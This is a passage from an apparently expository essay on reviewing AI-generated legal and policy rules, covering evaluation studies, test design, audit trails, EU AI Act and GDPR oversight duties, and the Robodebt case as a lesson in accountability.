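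In all, 400 drafts passed. Six annotators selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert then checked their work. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 were bad. Each annotator judged different drafts, so there is no way to tell how often two of them would have agreed.

The individual errors are more informative. In one scenario, a manufacturer hires a health provider to examine its machine operators, then asks for the medical details, including anxiety scores, for its own personnel system. The GDPR allows the provider to process this data for occupational health. The generated rules were logically consistent, but they treated the whole health programme as one unit and so extended the permission to the employer's personnel department, which was legally wrong.

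Another generated program gave customers the right to obtain their data only after the company had verified their identity. The company should check who is asking before it hands over the data, but the right exists before that check.

The program could also return the correct answer from wrong or missing facts, and a test that checked only the answer would not catch this. One scenario described an app with a lawful consent screen and asked about a plan to tick the advertising box in advance. The agent recorded the facts of the existing screen instead of the planned one. In other cases, it may have extracted no facts, so the program could not derive anything and returned the expected "no".

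Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agents handle provisions with explicit conditions well, but that people still have to check absolute rights, narrow exceptions, duties that someone can break by doing nothing, and rules that depend on a party's role. This list helps reviewers decide where to look, but the other provisions still need review, because the main example of a success and the identity error both concern Article 20, the right to move one's data to another service.

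The same nine researchers had also worked on an earlier study, *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), so the two are not independent evidence. PROLEG is a language based on Prolog that keeps exceptions separate from general rules. The team used one fixed prompt with a customised version of ChatGPT-5 to formalize Article 6, which lists the grounds for lawfully processing personal data. Legal experts checked the if-then rules, and PROLEG experts checked the code. The legal experts found several kinds of problem, which differ in how much they matter:

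| What the model did | Example | Could it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Turned one factor into a fixed rule | Consent is never free if a service requires it unnecessarily | Yes |
| Left out a condition | A request for consent must use clear language | Yes |
| Narrowed a term | "Vital interest" covers only life and physical integrity | Yes, if the experts are right |
| Added a phrase | "Without an EU legal mandate" | Possibly |
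| Placed similar conditions inconsistently | Proof of consent is in the main rule, but the right to withdraw it is in a sub-rule | Not by itself |
| Stated the obvious | "Data is processed" | No |

The experts object that "vital interests" can also cover private property, but this is open to dispute. Recital 46, in the GDPR's explanatory introduction, refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person, and the prompt had told the model to consult the recitals. A reviewer who widened the rule to include property might be correcting an error or introducing one.

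The PROLEG study, presented as a proof of concept, reports no error counts and doesn't compare decisions before and after the experts' corrections. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model would not settle what counts as a vital interest.

### Errors caught by tools and by people

In engineering, software can reject more of a model's mistakes before a reviewer sees them. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes rules for checking the data behind the European Train Control System, which supervises how far and how fast trains may travel. Claude wrote 82 rules under human review. One requires transponders in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. The rules are formulas for a constraint solver, not a logic program, but someone still has to check that they match the railway specifications.

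Running the tools exposed some errors. Early distance rules failed because they ignored the solver's units, in which 5 metres is 500. Claude also wrote a test scenario that parsed correctly but did not load in the railway simulator because it lacked the required digital fingerprints. Other mistakes concerned meaning, such as confusing a position on one stretch of track with a position on the whole network. Lecomte and Germain report that these errors were caught by "the toolchain or by a reviewer", without separating the two.

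They also ran 42 of the rules on track data with planted errors. Seven rules reported violations, all of which matched planted errors. Another 28 reported no problem, though some of these might be too lax to detect a violation. The other seven remain untested because the data contained no relevant equipment.

The company lists eight kinds of material for people to check, each with a reviewer, a reference document and grounds for rejection. Reviewers even check the violations that the solver reports, because the rule may be wrong rather than the data. But only 22 of the 82 rules come from the official specifications, so reviewers have to rely on engineering practice for the other 60. The specifications also contain 21 rules that the team could check with its track data but has not yet written, and reviewing the existing rules won't add them.

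Lecomte and Germain plan to publish the number of rejected and corrected items later. So far, they document only one rejection in detail, the one by the simulator. They work for the company that makes the solver, so an outside team should repeat the count.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports a test in which reviewers read code containing a planted error. Catala is a programming language for statutes in which the code sits next to the legal text. After a short introduction, 18 law students in France who had never programmed read Catala code for part of an American tax law. The researchers had replaced a ≤ in the code with a ≥. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code exactly matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

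Merigoux and colleagues consider this very encouraging after a two-hour session. But it is worrying for a company that relies on such certificates, because the other five would have approved a wrong limit. Experienced staff should do better, since the students didn't know American tax law. Still, the result fits the tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues found among people checking formal specifications.

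### What counts as correct

Every measure of improvement depends on which answers researchers treat as correct, and qualified people may disagree about that. Comparing drafts with each other, as Vernie and Grabmair did, can reveal unclear rules but can't show whether a review made a program more correct.

One option is to use an expert-written program. Graus did this with decision models behind the Dutch permit website, an advantage of which is that people rely on them every day. But an expert's program can contain clutter. Of the 24 models that Graus tested for regulatory outcomes, 17 contained a placeholder that is always false. Leaving these out raised agreement between GPT-5.1's versions and the originals from 43% to 57%.

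Comparing the structure of the programs can be even more misleading. For alarm system permits, the experts used nine decision tables and GPT-5.1 used two. The two versions had a structural similarity of only 0.37 but gave the same result for every combination of inputs.

Comparing results with official calculators or test suites avoids this problem. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes a new implementation of the French tax rules that passed every test for the old system. This is strong evidence that the new software can replace the old, but the new software would also reproduce any legal mistake in the tests' expected results.

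The developers of Catala found such a mistake in French benefit software. They had formalized the family-benefit rules, and their results matched the official simulator's in every test case they compared. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they examined its source code, which is part of a public project called OpenFisca. The code omitted an exception that exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits. Their test cases had evidently not included such a family, so the comparison had not revealed the error. OpenFisca's code was corrected after they reported it.

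A third option is to compare a program with records of real decisions. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, did this for a Korean law that defines small and medium-sized enterprises. Listed companies must state in their annual reports whether they have this status. Bae wrote a program from the law and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies. The results matched 89.1% of the statements.

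When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, a transitional provision outside the main text of the law let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Adding this provision and a rule that companies can use a grace period only once raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 by about five percentage points. The records showed the importance of the transitional provision, which a reviewer who compared the program only with the main text would have missed.

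The statements also provided evidence about a disputed sentence. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for a three-year grace period. The transitional provision denies this grace period to the companies it protects, but it is unclear whether they can still receive it once the protection ends. Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. The two readings give different results for 189 of the statements. Of these, 130 fit the reading that the companies never get the grace period, and 59 fit the reading that they can get it later. A practising lawyer also preferred the first reading.

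Such records can't settle what the law means, because the companies assess themselves and some may repeat last year's sentence. Small errors in the data can also matter. About 2% of Bae's original labels were wrong, and the split between the readings was close until Bae corrected those labels.

The Korean study also shows how much a score can depend on what the programs are compared with. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs from legal provisions that Bae's software had selected. The programs agreed with Bae's program in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%. The higher figure alone would make the task look almost solved. The lower figure isn't a pure measure of legal accuracy either, because some facts were missing. In a sample of 60 disagreements between Bae's program and the statements, about a third pointed to ownership tests that the program left out, and about a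 quarter to grace periods that companies had used before the data began.

Records are no longer an independent check on a program once someone has used them to revise it. Bae chose the start of the grace period partly because that choice fitted the statements better, raising agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%. To check the choice, Bae randomly divided the companies into two halves 1,000 times, each time making the choice on one half and testing it on the other. Every division led to the same choice. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual companies determined the result, but the test can't detect a mistake that companies in both halves share.

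For the parental-leave policy, each standard could reveal Ben's wrongful refusal or hide it:

| Standard | Reveals the error if | Hides the error if |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's program | The expert includes 12 months | The expert also misreads "12+" |
| An existing leave calculator | Its limit is right and a test uses 12 months | It has the same fault, or no test uses 12 months |
| Past decisions | Managers granted leave at exactly 12 months | They refused it, or nobody with 12 months applied |

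A company should therefore use more than one standard where it can, and have the policy's owner decide the cases on which they differ.

### A fair test at equal reviewer time

The existing studies don't show whether a company should spend money on more human review or on better automatic checks. None had a control group, and in the Amazon and railway cases, the system's developers also ran the review. The AgenticDomiKnowS user study mainly showed how quickly people could build programs, and the PolicySummarizer user study, by Vatsa and colleagues, tested how well people understood a policy, so neither measured the effect of review.

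Amazon's sample is also smaller than it looks. Tests of one policy often fail together because they use the same rules. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two tests, n tests provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
```

With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 62 airline tests give about as much information as nine independent tests. Reliably detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 3.2% to 1% would take about 650 independent tests in each group. A trial therefore needs to draw its questions from many policies.

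It also needs a group without reviewers, because language models can greatly improve their own programs using a solver's output, as Ishay and Lee found. In a simple comparison of the first draft with the final version, a reviewer could get the credit for improvements that software would have made anyway. Every group should therefore start with the same program, after automatic repair has finished. The organisers could then assign reviewers at random and give each of them, say, four hours per policy:

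| Group | How the reviewers spend the four hours |
|---|---|
| No reviewers | The automatically repaired program stays as it is |
| Reading | They compare the rules with the source text and correct them |
| Judging results | They decide edge cases, and software uses the answers to revise the rules |
| Writing tests | They write cases with expected results, and a model revises the program until it passes |

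The four hours have to include preparation and any training in the notation. Otherwise, a method could look efficient only because much of the work wasn't counted. Different people should review each policy under each method, so that an unusually easy policy doesn't favour one group.

The trial should count the correct rules that a review breaks as well as the errors it fixes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports both counts for automatic repair. When a language model diagnosed the faults, repair broke more specifications than it fixed: 1,006 of the 8,559 that had been correct (11.8%). When ordinary software diagnosed them, repair broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). Amazon's case study gives only totals before and after review, so it doesn't show how often its reviewers broke something that was correct.

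People who take no part in the review should prepare the test cases in advance and keep them secret until the review ends. Reliable past decisions are a good source. For other cases, several experts should answer separately. If they disagree because the text is unclear, the case should not have a single right answer, and reviewers should get credit for flagging it to the policy's owner but not for guessing.

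The trial should use current models, because older ones may make human review look more useful than it now is. In Han and colleagues' tax test, even GPT-6's first program got few returns wrong. When a program has few errors, reviewers have less to correct and more working rules that they could break by mistake. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to see. The organisers could plant extra errors to measure what reviewers notice, but should report those results separately from results on the model's own mistakes.

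## Accountability for decisions made by generated rules

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions but doesn't eliminate them, so a company also has to explain and correct the ones that get through. If the leave program wrongly refuses Ben and he asks why, someone has to trace the refusal to the rule that tests for `> 12`. Someone also needs the authority to grant Ben his leave and have the rule changed. Finally, someone has to answer for the mistake by explaining it to Ben, making up for his loss and facing consequences if they were careless.

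A company can have any of these without the others. If it keeps perfect logs but lets nobody overrule the program, Ben gets an accurate explanation but still doesn't get his leave. If a manager grants the leave without looking for the cause of the refusal, the program will refuse the next employee with 12 months. An executive can be formally responsible for all personnel software and never learn that this rule exists.

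### From Ben's refusal back to the approver

Tracing a decision requires records from when the company created the program and from when the program decided the case. The last column shows what these records might contain for Ben.

| Record | What it must hold | Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Result, date, program version and anyone who confirmed it | Refused on 4 May by version 7, with no person involved |
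| Facts | Each value and its origin, plus the original wording if a model translated it | Full time, 12 months, both from the personnel database |
| Derivation | The rules tried and the conditions that failed | `eligible(ben)` failed at 12 > 12, so `refused(ben)` followed |
| Rule | Exact text and all earlier versions | `M > 12`, unchanged since the first draft |
| Source | The sentence and the edition of the document | "12+ months", January edition of the handbook |
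| Generation | Versions of the model, task instructions and vocabulary, and the model's unedited output | Instructions version 3, which did not explain "+" |
| Approval | Who approved the rule, when, with what authority, what they saw and any objections | The personnel manager, on 12 January, after seeing the rule and one test with 18 months |
| Correction | Who can reverse the decision, who can change the rule and how to appeal | The personnel director, the policy's owner and a form on the staff website |

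An investigator who works down the table finds that the facts and the derivation are right, but the rule doesn't match its source. The generation record shows that the model wrote the rule under version 3 of the instructions, which is a reason to check every other limit it wrote under that version. The approval record helps the investigator judge the manager fairly. It shows that the screen displayed only one test, which could not have revealed the error, so whoever chose that test shares the responsibility.

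The company should save the model's output as well as the model's name, because a model can change without a new name or version and may not produce `> 12` again. Asking the model later why it chose `>` would only produce a new explanation, which may be unrelated to the original choice.

### What a proof trace leaves out

The solver can produce the derivation automatically, but the derivation is only part of the explanation. Ben's shows only that 12 is not greater than 12. Dora's was equally tidy, although it started from the wrong length of service. Carla's would list the conditions she failed to meet, but not the handbook sentence about part-time employees, because that sentence never became a rule. A derivation also can't show whether the approver read the rule or whether the policy is legal.

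A refusal based on negation as failure needs a fuller trace than an approval. One successful proof is enough to explain why a company approved Ana's leave. To explain why it refused Ben's, the company has to list every rule that could have made him eligible and the condition on which each one failed.

Ben may find it more useful to know what would have changed the result. A solver can search for the smallest change to the facts of his case that leads to approval, which here is one more month of service. If the company tells him that he would have qualified with 13 months, he can object that the handbook asks for 12.

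### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies only to "AI systems", and it isn't obvious that a logic program is one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include expert systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, but exclude basic data processing that follows fixed rules written by people. The Act's introduction also excludes systems whose rules were defined solely by "natural persons". That exclusion is hard to apply when a language model wrote the rules, and harder when a model also translates each case. A generated leave program therefore probably counts as an AI system, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

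The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, lists a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits as high-risk, even though a case handler receives the recommendation. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard likewise reads the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems to mean that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the category.

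The high-risk list, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also includes systems for decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships". The European Commission's *Employment* examples cover shifts, pay and assignment to posts, but not leave. Ben's employer would still be wise to assume that its program is covered.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

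- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop it safely.

These duties fall on the provider, who develops the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, who uses it, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that builds its own leave program may be both provider and deployer. It must also inform affected employees and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

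Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the leave program, because if the company discovered the `> 12` error after a year, it would no longer have the early logs it needed to find the people it had wrongly refused. Privacy law limits how long the company can keep personal data, so it should base the retention period on how long employees have to challenge a decision.

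None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including employment and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
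| Already in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company that starts using its leave program in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years. Its lawyers would have to judge whether regenerating all the rules from a new handbook counts as a significant change in design.

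### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whether or not the software counts as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of parental leave would very likely have such an effect. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22, so companies should check the text in force.

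Courts have made it harder for a company to argue that a refusal was not "solely" automated because a manager signed it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks. The agency argued that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's decision drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a manager nearly always follows the leave program, the program's output may itself count as an automated decision.

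An Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar result in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber's staff had taken part in the decisions, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

People can also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula alone wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Logic programs have an advantage here, since a solver can work out exactly what would have changed Ben's result. Giving him the Prolog rule and its proof trace probably wouldn't satisfy the court.

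### Approving a rule and approving a decision

Suppose the personnel manager approves the leave rules in January and the program then decides 5,000 requests. It is unclear how many of those decisions a person has overseen.

There are strong practical reasons to approve the rules rather than review each decision. Correcting `> 12` once fixes every later case, while a manager who reviewed decisions would have to notice the same error each time. Reviewing 5,000 decisions at five minutes each would also take more than 400 hours.

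The person who approves the rules has seen none of the applicants. If a language model translates the requests and gets the facts wrong in 1% of them, the program decides 50 out of 5,000 requests on wrong facts, even if every rule is correct.

| | Approving a rule | Approving a decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The rule, its source and some test cases | One applicant's facts and result |
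| What the person can catch | Errors that would affect many people | Wrong facts and unusual circumstances |
| What the person can miss | Errors in translating later cases | A faulty rule that produces plausible results |
| Main cost | Expert time before use | Time for every case, and fatigue |

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use and reverse its output in a particular situation, so approving the rules in advance isn't enough by itself. The article requires people to confirm every decision only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people normally have to confirm each identification. For a leave program, monitoring the results and having the power to intervene could be enough.

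Approving the rules does even less to satisfy Article 22, which concerns individual decisions. People approve almost all software before an organisation uses it, so if approval made the later decisions partly human, the article would hardly ever apply.

A reasonable arrangement is to let the program grant clear requests and have a manager decide every refusal. The manager needs the facts, the relevant handbook sentence, enough time and the authority to disagree with the program. Planted requests that the program wrongly refuses can show whether the manager is really checking.

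### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented example of a faulty rule that automated decisions on a large scale. Officials at the Department of Human Services, not a language model, developed the rule in 2014 and 2015. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, but the same failures of accountability could equally occur with a generated program.

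The scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits because they had under-reported their wages. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, it took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. In Prolog, the rule would look roughly like this:

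```
averaged(P, A)       :- annual_income(P, Y), A is Y / 26.
under_reported(P, F) :- reported(P, F, R), averaged(P, A), A > R,
                        \+ disproved(P, F).
```

A person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no wages for that time. The rule assigns them $1,000 for each of those fortnights, so they appear to have hidden $13,000. The last condition works like negation as failure. The department treated the shortfall as real and demanded money back unless the person proved otherwise, sometimes for periods several years earlier.

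The Robodebt scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the main automated phase.

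The program's designers intended it to use averaging, but averaging conflicted with the Social Security Act. Checking the program against their intentions would therefore not have exposed the problem. A reviewer of generated rules can face the same situation when a company's handbook is unlawful.

Some officials knew about the conflict before the scheme began. In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the inquiry found no evidence that the department passed the advice on at the time. Several people and bodies could still have stopped or challenged the scheme:

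| Who | What they could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Social Services | Insist on a change in the law first | The proposal went ahead without one |
| Minister for Social Services | Refuse to let officials develop it | Authorised further work on 20 February 2015 |
| Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee | Reject it | Approved it on 25 March 2015 |
| Department of Human Services | Stop the demands | Paused the scheme in January 2017, then resumed it |
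| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Report publicly that it was unlawful | Concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law |

The committee and the Ombudsman both worked from misleading material. The royal commission found that the proposal the committee's ministers approved mentioned neither the averaging rule nor the legal obstacle. It also found that the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed, but without the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money.

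Establishing who was accountable for the scheme took much longer. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026, 11 years after the approval, that two of them, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister at the time. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions from its own investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

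Both findings of corruption were about misleading other officials, not about designing or approving an unlawful rule. Investigators could later reconstruct in great detail who had approved what and when, but this traceability didn't protect anyone while the scheme was running.

### The case for a named approver, and who takes the blame

Only a person with authority can commit the company to an interpretation of an unclear rule. A named approver also gives Ben someone to ask, and an approver who has to sign a rule has a reason to demand evidence first.

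Naming a reviewer does little to prove oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies often rely on an organisational chart as proof. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, where the reviewer can escalate a problem and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Robodebt had identifiable approvers with ample authority, but they would also have needed to see the rule itself and the legal advice against it. An approval record should therefore include what the approver saw and any objections.

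In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. Public accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes.

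A personnel manager who has to approve 400 rules in an afternoon will probably miss some errors, and the approval record will make the manager the easiest person to blame. If most reviewers would miss an error, as most of the students willing to certify the Catala code did, it is unfair to blame one reviewer for missing it.

The remedy is to hold people responsible for what they control. The manager can fairly be held responsible for approving a rule if they saw Ben's edge case and had enough time to consider it. Whoever set the deadline should answer for a rushed review, and the policy's owner should answer for a sentence left unclear after a reviewer flagged it. Approvers also need the power to refuse without being penalised. If refusing would delay a launch that executives have already announced, the approval is largely a formality.

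### When oversight makes a bad system look acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People mostly could not do what the policies expected of them, such as recognising when the advice was wrong. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed systems and shift responsibility to the front-line staff who are supposed to correct them.

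Much of the research behind this argument concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer can't look up the right answer to these. Policy rules are easier to check, because a reviewer can compare `> 12` with "12+ months" and test the result for Ben. Human review may therefore work better for generated rules than for risk scores. Green's point about legitimacy still applies, because a company could use an approval step to justify automating a clause, such as "case-by-case" refunds, that should have stayed with its staff.

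Green would instead require an institution to justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. For the leave program, the evidence could come from held-out cases and planted errors. The company should decide in advance which results would rule out using the program. This takes more work than adding an approval button, and a small company may reasonably choose to have a manager keep deciding its 30 leave requests a year.

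Independent review helps if the reviewers can examine the system for themselves. Australia's Ombudsman was independent but relied on what the departments supplied. An outside reviewer of the leave program should be able to read the rules and legal advice, choose test cases and run the program. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the royal commission recommended publishing business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle but promised only to consider creating the audit body.

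Appeals can correct errors that everyone else has missed, because applicants know their own circumstances. But appeals help only people who complain, and those who most need the money may be the least able to gather the evidence. An appeal can also correct one decision and leave the rule in place. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in five Robodebt cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal and kept using averaging on other people.

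A successful appeal should therefore start a search for the cause. If Ben wins, the policy's owner should correct the rule, run the new version on all past requests and contact everyone whose result changes, whether or not they complained.
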